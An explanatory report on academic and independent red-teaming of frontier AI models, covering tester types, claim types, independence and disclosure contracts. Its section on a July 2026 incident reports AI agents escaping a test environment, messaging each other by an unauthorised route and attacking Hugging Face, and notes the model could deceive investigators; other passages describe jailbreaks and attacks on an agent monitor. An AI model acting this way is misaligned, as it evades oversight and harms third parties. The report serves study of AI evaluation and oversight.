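# Academic and Independent Red-Teaming of Frontier AI Models: Strengths, Limits and Trade-offs

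## What research-based red-teaming is and who does it

AI red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Developers, the companies that train AI models, do much of it themselves. Outsiders also do it, including commercial security firms, government institutes and research-based testers. The research-based testers are university labs, non-profit institutes, research companies and individuals whose testing grows out of research and who usually intend to publish. Most of the argument about them concerns frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best performance of the day.

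### Red teaming, evaluation and audit

People often mix red teaming up with two neighbouring activities. An evaluation is a defined test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is a structured check of a company's claims or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a formal opinion. (Usage varies. Brundage and colleagues call any activity that measures or characterises a model, or the organisation behind it, an evaluation, which would make red teaming one sort of evaluation.)

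Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot and states publicly that it will not help anyone grow a dangerous virus. An evaluator might ask the underlying model two hundred fixed laboratory questions, under the same conditions each time, and report its score alongside that of trained virologists. A red team would try to persuade the finished chatbot to help. Its members might pose as vaccine researchers, split a forbidden question into ten innocent ones or write in a rare language, and they would report the attacks that worked. An auditor would start with the developer's public statement and check whether the chatbot's filter ran on every version on sale, who approved the release, and whether repeating a sample of the tests gives the same results. The auditor would then sign an opinion on whether the statement is true.

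The answers can differ. A model with a poor score may still give a patient attacker one dangerous protocol, and a developer may pass an audit because it promised very little. Brundage and colleagues concede that checking trivial claims has limited value, so they want auditors to apply outside standards too. Frontier AI auditing, as they define it, is still mostly a proposal. They define four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and think the top two are not yet feasible. Several co-authors work for organisations that stand to gain business from such a regime.

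People disagree about what counts as red teaming. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* and found that the usual method is interactive prompting, in which a tester types requests to a model, reads the responses and adapts. Interviewees with a security background objected because, in their field, a penetration test probes the exposed surface of a system, while a red team examines the whole organisation, including its people and procedures. One of them said of his job, "It was to tell you that you needed to have a risk assessment." The objection is a fair warning about scope, since a tester who sees only a chat window can't find out whether anyone at the company reads the alerts. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), AI red teaming still lacks a coherent theoretical foundation, though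 practitioners broadly aim at coverage, a complete view of the ways a system could do harm.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks, elicitation and access

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training that teaches a model to refuse, a filter on its inputs or outputs, or a monitor that flags suspicious accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak is a single pattern that works across many. Universal jailbreaks are much more serious because whoever finds one can share it with people who have no jailbreaking skill.

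Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give. The tester improves the instructions, lets the model try again after mistakes, and connects it to tools and memory through software called a harness. Without elicitation, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester didn't try hard enough. Refusals can also lower scores, because a model that declines a virology question gets the same zero as one that doesn't know the answer. Testers who want to measure ability therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request. Testers of safeguards need the product exactly as the public gets it.

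How much of a model a tester can see matters as much as which version they test. With black-box access, the tester sees only inputs and outputs, which Brundage and colleagues consider typical of most third-party evaluation today. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or its written-out intermediate reasoning. White-box access includes everything, even the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

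When a model refuses a request, a black-box tester sees the refusal and guesses again. A grey-box tester might see that the model gave a compliant opening word a probability of one in a thousand, and that a new wording raised it to one in fifty. The model still refuses, but the tester knows the new wording helped. A white-box tester can compute gradients, which show how a small change to any part of the input would shift that probability, and use a program to search for text that makes the model comply. They can also inspect activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer, for signs of knowledge that doesn't appear in the output.

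### A short history

Singh and colleagues trace red-teaming back to the Catholic Church's devil's advocates, military war games, and the "tiger teams" that checked the reliability of aerospace vehicles. It took its present form in computer security. In the 1980s, newspapers and governments treated hackers as criminals. In 1998, the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify about weak computer security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders for the bugs they found. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018.

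In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, developers tried several ways of red-teaming. DeepMind had one language model write test prompts for another. OpenAI brought in experts to probe its image generator DALL·E 2. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack a chatbot and let them decide what counted as harmful.

OpenAI had outside specialists probe GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, which made this kind of testing widely known. One group, the evaluation team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. That team later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). In August 2023, DEF CON, the largest annual computer security conference, hosted a public red-teaming event. Singh and colleagues report that participants looked for 21 kinds of vulnerability, such as factual errors and bias, in models from eight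 major developers, and scored points as in a hacking contest. The organisers published a dataset of the conversations that drew out harmful content.

Two months later, President Biden defined AI red teaming in an executive order as structured testing, often done "in collaboration with developers of AI". The definition fits an invited tester better than a researcher who attacks a product without asking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists the order as rescinded.

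Mass public exercises did not become routine, and in late 2025 *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* described broad support for them but few attempts. Activity grew instead among organised testers. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, set out its members' practices in the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The report presents outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate", which leaves much to the developer's discretion. Testers from universities and non-profits launched the AI Evaluator Forum and a new standard for independent evaluations. The AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's testing body, reports that an international network of such institutes has completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators.

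In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, estimates that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this kind of work.

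### First, second and third party

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how auditors in other industries classify audits by who does them and for whom. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract with the company does the checking or hires someone to do it, as a city would if it bought facial recognition software and had it tested for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body is hired to do the checking, usually against standards fixed in advance.

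Under this convention, a hired outsider can still be a third party. Raji and colleagues give the example of Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. But the label is unsettled, since their paper also cites a consultancy hired by the audited company when it warns of conflicts of interest in first- and second-party audits.

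The contractor arguably belongs a class lower because the developer picks the contractor, agrees the scope and may control what is published. Raji and colleagues cite the case of HireVue, a maker of hiring software, which hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product. HireVue controlled publication, and conflicting accounts of the audit followed. Raji and colleagues' own test for "external" oversight is even stricter, since it rules out any employment or contractual tie to the company under scrutiny. Read literally, that would exclude even an unpaid non-profit that signs an agreement to see a model before release.

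Developers use the words more loosely. Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog, reported that Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described the company's three forms of outside evaluation at an October 2024 workshop: red teamers it recruits, specialist assessors such as government institutes, and independent research. Her examples of independent research were work that OpenAI funded and a collaboration with Stanford. The three categories did not include researchers who test a product uninvited. Readers who see "third-party tested" in a developer's report can therefore conclude only that someone who was not an employee took part, and would need the terms of the contract to learn more.

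### The kinds of tester and what each is rewarded for

Different kinds of testers have different funding and standing, which probably affects the tests they choose. Much of the discussion of this effect below is inference from incentives, with some support from the testers' own disclosures.

University labs doing this work include Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, MIT's computer science laboratory and Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois. Academics advance by publishing, and journals and conferences favor new results, so researchers can publish a new class of attack but seldom a rerun of last year's test on this year's model. The focus on publishing also affects how they disclose flaws. Nicholas Carlini, who was a penetration tester before he moved into machine learning research, said at a workshop covered by Freedom to Tinker that security testing has settled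 rules about whom to warn and when, but that his routine for AI flaws was to write a paper and post it online.

METR, Transluce, SecureBio and Redwood Research are non-profits that depend on their reputations and on donors. They tend to focus on the dangers they were founded to study, such as biological risks for SecureBio and loss of human control over AI for Redwood. METR is funded by donations but also receives model access and computing credit from AI companies. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and free use of products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It added that it takes no other payment from the companies or their staff and has autonomy over its research methods. Even an institute that takes no fees could lose access to a developer's next model if it offends the developer.

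Research companies sell their expertise in testing models. Irregular assessed the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, and Gray Swan runs open contests in breaking models. Apollo Research, known for testing whether models scheme against their users, was a non-profit until this year. Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was leaving the charity that had housed it and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It said that a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It has raised money from investors and is building a separate product arm, starting with tools for monitoring AI coding agents. To protect its purpose, it reserved one of its three board seats, and a sixth seat if the board grows that large, for directors independent of the company and its funders. Apollo is first seeking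 customers at the frontier of building or using AI agents, so it may end up selling software to a developer whose model it is also testing. The independent board seats are a sensible but untested precaution against that conflict.

Individuals and crowds test models for prize money, for standing among their peers or out of curiosity. They are numerous and varied, and they try things that professionals may not think of. When there is a bounty, its rules influence what they test. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the channels for reporting AI flaws, notes that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme, so a hunter who needs the money has little reason to work on the fourth. People who test without an invitation also take a legal risk, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbors, rules that protect good-faith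 researchers, to encourage more of them to take part.

Commercial security and assurance firms are paid by their clients and want repeat business. Adelard, a British consultancy, works on the assurance of complex systems. In September 2026, Accenture, a much larger consulting firm, became the first outside evaluator embedded at Anthropic. These firms can staff a long engagement and follow a set procedure, and they test what the client has asked about. They may also have other business with the client. NPR found that Accenture already had a separate arrangement to promote the use of Anthropic's products in large companies, and that neither firm's press release mentioned the possible conflict.

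Government institutes answer to ministers. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary directed CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. Neither institute has to publish papers or earn fees, but a new government can change its mandate, and a public body can miss a question that outsiders think obvious. Raji and colleagues recall that NIST tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. NIST did so only after *Gender Shades*, an audit by outside researchers, prompted it to, and found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American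 people up to 100 times as often as white men.

These categories overlap. Jacob Steinhardt is a professor at Berkeley and chief executive of Transluce, and Sarah Schwettmann works at both MIT and Transluce. The UK AI Security Institute partners with METR and helps fund it. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that houses some AI company staff, and that some people on the evaluation in question had close personal ties to company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, told NPR that this is hard to avoid because anyone with the necessary expertise has probably already had contact with the companies.

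## Choosing a tester to fit the question

Fernley is an invented company that sells furniture online to customers in Britain and Germany. It plans to launch a customer-service agent in ten weeks. The agent runs on another company's frontier model, which makes Fernley a deployer, an organisation that builds a product or service on someone else's model. The agent will read customers' messages, look up orders, change delivery addresses and refund up to €200 without human approval. Fernley's head of customer service wants an outside test before the launch. She has offers from a university lab that publishes new attacks on AI agents, a research company that tests models for developers and large businesses, and a compliance firm that already checks how Fernley handles personal data. She has asked all three whether the agent is safe.

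Fernley's position is common. Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people meet AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that deploy it. But no tester can answer Fernley's question as she has put it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test beyond the specific settings it used. A tester might report that two people tried for 40 hours and got four improper refunds. Whether the agent is safe would still depend on who will attack it and how much Fernley can afford to lose. She would do better to write down the claim she wants checked before asking who is equipped to check it.

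### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims that testers examine into three kinds. A capability claim is about what a system can do when the tester gets its best performance. A safeguard claim is about how well a system's protections withstand a particular kind of attack, and a comparison claim is about how systems perform under equivalent conditions. Fernley could ask whether the agent can resolve a disputed delivery without help (capability), whether a dishonest customer can talk it into refunding a lamp he never bought (safeguard), and whether a cheaper model would do the job as well (comparison).

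Each kind of claim needs a different test. For a capability claim, the tester should use the strongest harness and largest budget a capable user would reasonably use. OpenAI cites a hacking evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. A tester who could afford only the smaller budget would have reported weaker performance.

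Comparing models requires fixed tasks, scoring and budgets, even if the shared setup doesn't elicit every model's best performance. A score that is useful for comparison can therefore be a poor estimate of what a model can do.

Testers of safeguards have to be about as capable as the attackers those safeguards are likely to face. When the Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, built a custom harness that kept the jailbreak going after the safeguards blocked it, and applied it to every malicious request on OpenAI's list. Typing prompts by hand would have supported only a narrower claim about resistance to simple prompting. A test can also exaggerate the danger if the tester is much more capable than the likely attackers. Fernley, for example, is more likely to face opportunists than a government laboratory.

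Cost per success helps here, and OpenAI recommends that testers consider reporting it. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c/p* on average. Suppose a trick works on Fernley's agent 2% of the time and each scripted attempt costs €0.10. The attacker then spends €5 on average to get a refund of up to €200. A report that gave only the 2% success rate would make the agent look fairly robust.

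OpenAI admits in a footnote that the scheme doesn't settle how outsiders should test what a model tends to do when nobody is attacking it. Fernley faces this question too, since the agent might promise refunds against company policy to customers who merely ask politely, and a jailbreak test alone wouldn't reveal that.

### Running a test, reviewing a method, asking experts

The next decision is how much of the work the outsider should do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three functions. In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own assessment by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design or examining whether the results support the conclusion. In robustness work, the outsider tests the same safety claim by other methods, including attacks on the safeguards. In supplementation, the outsider provides the developer with expertise or labor,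 and may not be checking a claim.

Confirmation is narrower than robustness work, but it isn't always easy. To rerun a test properly, the outsider may need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum concedes are often difficult to get. Reviewing the design mainly requires documents and people who understand them. A review can show that a biology quiz measures general knowledge of microbes and gives little evidence about weapons risk, but it can't catch mistakes made while running the quiz.

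OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case where the company chose to have outsiders review its own testing. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone could download, OpenAI was concerned that someone would retrain it to help with biological attacks or hacking. It retrained the model that way itself to see how dangerous it could become, then spent several weeks taking outside assessors, including METR, through the records and the method. The assessors' recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of them.

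OpenAI plausibly argued for a review on the grounds that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and skill for retraining on that scale. The reviewers therefore judged experiments that OpenAI had run, using records it had supplied. They could assess whether the method was sound, but their review was not a second measurement of the results.

Subject experts can spot the one step in a protocol that would defeat a beginner, which a fixed set of questions may miss. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave specialists a helpful-only model and had them work through biological scenarios they devised themselves. The specialists then scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. These scores are still informed opinions about novices, and measuring the effect would require watching novices try.

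Fernley already employs subject experts. Its complaints staff know which stories dishonest customers tell, and an outside tester who spends a morning with these staff will attack more realistically.

### Matching the claim to the tester

The matches below are largely inferences from each kind of tester's skills and incentives, and a good individual tester may break the pattern.

| Claim to check | Who suits it | Who suits it less | Why |
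|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous or difficult task | Research company or non-profit with subject experts; government institute for classified subjects | Compliance firm | Weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless |
| The safeguards stop known attacks | Research company or commercial security firm | University lab, if the test must recur | The tester needs current attacks and must rerun them after each fix |
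| The safeguards stop attacks that nobody has published | University lab, specialist non-profit or skilled individuals | Compliance firm | Finding something new is what researchers get credit for |
| One model does a job better than another | Commercial benchmark company | Open-ended red team | The tasks must stay fixed and private |
| The developer's own test was sound | Academics or non-profits who know the method | Crowd of prize hunters | The work is reading designs and data |
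| The model behaves well when nobody attacks it | Non-profit or research company that studies such behaviour | Crowd of prize hunters | Someone must read long records of ordinary work |
| The company followed its own procedures | Compliance or assurance firm | University lab | The evidence lies in approvals, logs and interviews |

One or two people can find new vulnerabilities. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several. In October an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR's *Updates* describe its own work, so the judgement that the vulnerabilities were new is METR's, but they are a useful guide to the staff a small, specialised job needs.

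University labs seem weakest at repeat testing, because journals seldom publish reruns. Non-profits don't necessarily have this weakness. METR lists 15 entries for model evaluations, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and it did three of them without the developer's involvement. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that Gray Swan, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, appears as a security evaluator in 11 recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model at release. Repeat testing matters a great deal to a deployer because the developer may update the model underneath the agent, and earlier results then no longer describe the product in use.

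Testing speed depends on the job and on who sets the deadline. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Before a release, testers have to fit the developer's schedule, and some told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks. They often share one connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can run a thorough test. Fernley's ten weeks seem long by comparison, but a university lab could still miss that deadline if its one suitable researcher is teaching or finishing a thesis.

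Commercial testers are stronger on customer support, which research groups have less reason to provide. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, has described it as accountable to the public. That is a good quality in a watchdog, but it doesn't help a retailer who needs someone to explain a finding to her engineers. Gray Swan plans to spend part of its new funding on a larger team for business customers.

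University labs also lose staff. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions hiring researchers out of top doctoral programmes, the people a university lab would need for a second round of testing. Commercial firms lose staff too, but are more likely to have a colleague ready to take over. A commissioner should ask who will do the work and request scripts and notes that a stranger could use to repeat it.

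### How much capacity there is

The best-known testers have recently found it much easier to raise money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares that with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported to the US tax authorities for all of 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but the rise is still large. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about $15 million for 2026, or $5 million for each of its three main lines of work.

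Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that a shortage of talent was holding the organisation back more than a shortage of money. METR had about 35 staff at the time and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's account of the interview. In its June report, METR sounded more positive and described strong interest from candidates. Both accounts could be accurate if METR can fill posts, but not as fast as the work arrives.

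Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic will give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk-assessment team. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website. If all six are among them, a single developer could take up much of the time of nearly a quarter of METR's technical staff. A deployer the size of Fernley is unlikely to be able to hire METR and probably shouldn't try.

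Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI builds benchmarks of the work that lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors do, and keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year. In August, Krishnan (2026) announced in *Series A* that the company had raised $40 million from investors, doubled its customer base and brought in eight times its revenue for all of 2025. He gave no revenue figure, so the eightfold growth may have started from very little. The hiring and the investment are better evidence that customers want comparisons.

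Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture will each commit at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for testing frontier models, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. Together, that averages at least $400 million a year, more than five times what METR raised in its best six months. The money will pay for plenty of staff, but the number of people who can find a new kind of flaw may grow more slowly.

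Test materials are becoming expensive as well. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, one where models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against buyers that include the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a model, which few university grants would cover.

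### Three investigators and six days

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated environment during a safety test and found an unauthorised way to message one another. They then spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit to study what the agents had done and why.

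The three had two days on site at first and six in all, over three visits, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. They had far more material than they could read. In their report of 26 August, they acknowledge handing much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

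Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, draws further details from the same report. He is a scathing critic of METR, and his commentary should be read with that in mind, but the details are specific. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, donated by OpenAI, to run an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. According to the report, their methods were not robust to deception by that model. For the first two visits they had 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, and they received the full set only on the third visit.

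So a short investigation by three people cost more in computing than many academic groups could raise, and people still read only part of the evidence. Extra donations would not have fixed this in time. METR had announced its $71 million twelve days before the report came out, but the money could not buy more days inside OpenAI or produce trained investigators by the end of the month. A large assurance firm might have sent twenty people, but probably few of them would have known what to look for in the agents' messages.

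The findings still have value, since the investigators disclosed the weakness themselves and the alternative was to rely on OpenAI's account alone. But a finding that a person has checked against the original transcripts deserves more trust than a statement about the whole incident that rests on an AI's summary. Anyone who commissions work on this scale should decide beforehand how many of the AI's readings a person will check, and should ask which findings were checked this way.

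### Fernley's choice

Fernley's head of customer service can now replace her question with the claim that neither an ordinary customer with an evening to spare nor a fraudster with a simple script can profitably get refunds that Fernley doesn't owe. This is a safeguard claim about a modest attacker, and she needs an answer within ten weeks and again after every update.

The compliance firm could tell her whether someone approved the refund limit and whether anyone reads the alerts. She will want that evidence eventually, but it won't show whether the agent gives way under pressure. The university lab is the most likely of the three to find a new attack. It may also want to spend its time on a weakness in the underlying model, which would make a better paper but which Fernley can't fix.

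The research company fits best, provided it names its testers and agrees to rerun the same attacks whenever the model changes. She can invite the lab in later, when a missed deadline would do her no harm. She may not need an outsider for the question about the cheaper model. Her own staff could run both models on 200 old complaints, under the same conditions, and compare the answers.

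## Payment, contracts and the right to publish

Fernley will pay the research company, choose which attacks matter, decide who reads the report and be free to cancel the contract. These terms are fine for a retailer deciding whether to launch a product, because Fernley would only lose money by fooling itself. An insurer should be warier if it later receives the same report as proof that the agent resists fraud.

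### Four parts of independence

An insurer would want to know who paid the tester, who set the scope of the testing, who controlled publication and who could end the relationship. A tester can be independent in one of these respects but not the others.

METR takes no payment for assessing risk, according to its home page. But when it reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments in 2025, OpenAI set the scope. METR could recommend only changes that related to catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also needed OpenAI's approval before posting its account of the review.

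FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has almost the opposite arrangement, which shows that a paid tester can, on paper, have more freedom to publish than an unpaid one. According to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, because free work would subsidise them. It caps this income at 10% of its yearly revenue, so losing it would hurt but should not force the organisation to close. FAR.AI reserves the right to publish any insight that doesn't disclose confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It does sign non-disclosure agreements and often can't discuss its tests of unreleased models, but it promises never to give up its freedom to comment on public ones.

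The power to end the relationship is the hardest of the four to see from outside. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot that assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside those companies. METR had no fee at stake, but a company could have withdrawn. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its need for strong working relationships affected the pilot's design. It offered each company the option of leaving silently, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim.

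Outsiders may not learn that an evaluator's relationship with a developer has worsened. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and covers METR's relationships with developers and its funding as well as technical secrets.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that test models before release. The excerpts appear to come from at least two contracts, since some refer to the tester as a "Supplier" and another refers to a "Researcher". A given tester may therefore have agreed to only some of these terms.

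| Term | What a tester may say | What needs OpenAI's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality (supplier) | Anything that is already public, that the tester already knew, or that someone else was entitled to pass on | Anything learned about OpenAI on the job, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the contract |
| Research publication (supplier) | Non-commercial findings, once OpenAI has approved them in writing | Every publication or disclosure of the tester's work |
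| Unreleased models (supplier) | Findings from versions that are public by the proposed publication date, still subject to approval | Outputs of any version that is still unreleased, and any findings made with it |
| Public versions (researcher) | Non-commercial research findings from the version on general release, without approval | Findings from any other version |
| Time limit (researcher) | Information that OpenAI disclosed more than two years ago | Trade secrets, for as long as they remain secret |
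| Legal duty (researcher) | Whatever a law or court order requires, after the tester has tried to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding | Anything beyond that requirement |

Suppose a university lab signs OpenAI's supplier terms, tests an unreleased model in March, and gets it to explain how to switch off the alarms at a water plant. OpenAI retrains the model and releases it in May. The lab still can't publish the March transcripts without permission, because the terms count unreleased versions and snapshots as "Non-Public Models". It can repeat the attack on the May model and, if the attack fails, ask OpenAI to approve a paper reporting that. Readers of that paper would learn that the released model resists the attack, but not that an earlier version complied.

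The same rule affects tests of dangerous abilities. A developer has good reason never to release a helpful-only model, so a supplier's findings from such a model could stay under OpenAI's control indefinitely. The researcher's two-year limit would help, unless OpenAI could claim the material as a trade secret.

The supplier excerpts set no deadline for approval and list no grounds for refusing it. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, and testers would benefit from a contract that specifies both grounds and a deadline. Accuracy is more open to interpretation than confidentiality. For example, a developer and a tester can agree on what a transcript says and still disagree about whether the model deceived its user.

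OpenAI says that it offers all its assessors compensation, as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, and that some decline it. It also says that payment never depends on the results, though this promise appears in the main text of its post and not in the contract excerpts. If OpenAI keeps the promise, a tester can report an embarrassing failure and still be paid. The promise doesn't cover being hired again, which probably matters more to a firm that expects to test several future models.

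### Fees, donations and free tokens

METR has tightened its rules on donations. In an undated post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by any employee of a frontier AI company.

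METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. These can be worth a lot of money, as the computing bill for the Hugging Face investigation showed. METR can't use tokens to pay salaries or rent, so they are a weaker inducement than cash, but it admits that free access encourages it to stay cordial.

Transluce publishes an Independence and Transparency Policy. It also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will take no payment for the November 2026 agreement, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, approves the staff it sends and may request redactions.

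Refusing fees, as METR and Transluce do, removes the most obvious motive for flattery and is easy for the public to understand. But it means that donors pay for work that benefits some very rich companies, and only groups that can raise donations can do it. FAR.AI's capped fees seem a reasonable alternative. For a reader who wants the full results, the right to publish probably matters more than the absence of a fee, because an unpaid tester's findings can still be blocked.

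### How publication review has worked

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed these terms in a note on independence. The two sides had an informal understanding that the review would cover confidential material and intellectual property, not conclusions about safety. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone.

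METR pointed out that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR still defended the arrangement. It argued that developers can share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, and that it is reasonable for them to check reports for accidental leaks.

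OpenAI approved a post containing this warning, which counts in its favour. But this is limited evidence. The public never sees the reports that developers block, so published posts can't show how often developers refuse approval.

METR's post on gpt-oss gives a rare example of what a developer asked a tester to remove. METR had recommended that OpenAI state clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. In discussing OpenAI's response, METR mentioned differences between the published research paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this reference because it regards pre-release drafts as confidential, and METR did so. METR called this the only material edit and said its conclusions hadn't changed. However, the reference was part of the evidence for METR's judgment that OpenAI had only partly met this recommendation, the only one of its six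 most urgent recommendations that METR rated that way.

Anthropic has since offered METR better terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees. SecureBio, which does narrower reviews for Anthropic, needs permission to publish its results, so publication rights can differ even between evaluators of the same company.

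Redactions can still remove a lot. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that the public version of its report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic lacks some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore can't fully check why METR is worried.

### FrontierMath and the cost of late disclosure

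In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. They were new and unpublished, so models could not have been trained on them. Leading models scored below 2%. The following month, OpenAI presented a new model, o3, that scored just over 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, as Fortune (2025) reported.

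A contractor for Epoch argued in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that Epoch should have disclosed the funding. The contractor also argued that contractors needed to know how a company might use their work before they agreed to do it, and cited a news article that had assured readers that AI companies couldn't train on the problems because they were unpublished, when in fact one AI company had access to them.

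Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would receive only the questions for those. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. Epoch had asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only ahead of o3's launch.

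Epoch conceded that the contract had always allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that many of them hadn't known. When it named OpenAI in December, it didn't say who owned the problems or who had access to the solutions. It promised to give future contributors this information before they took part, and to tell the public about sponsorship and data access without being asked.

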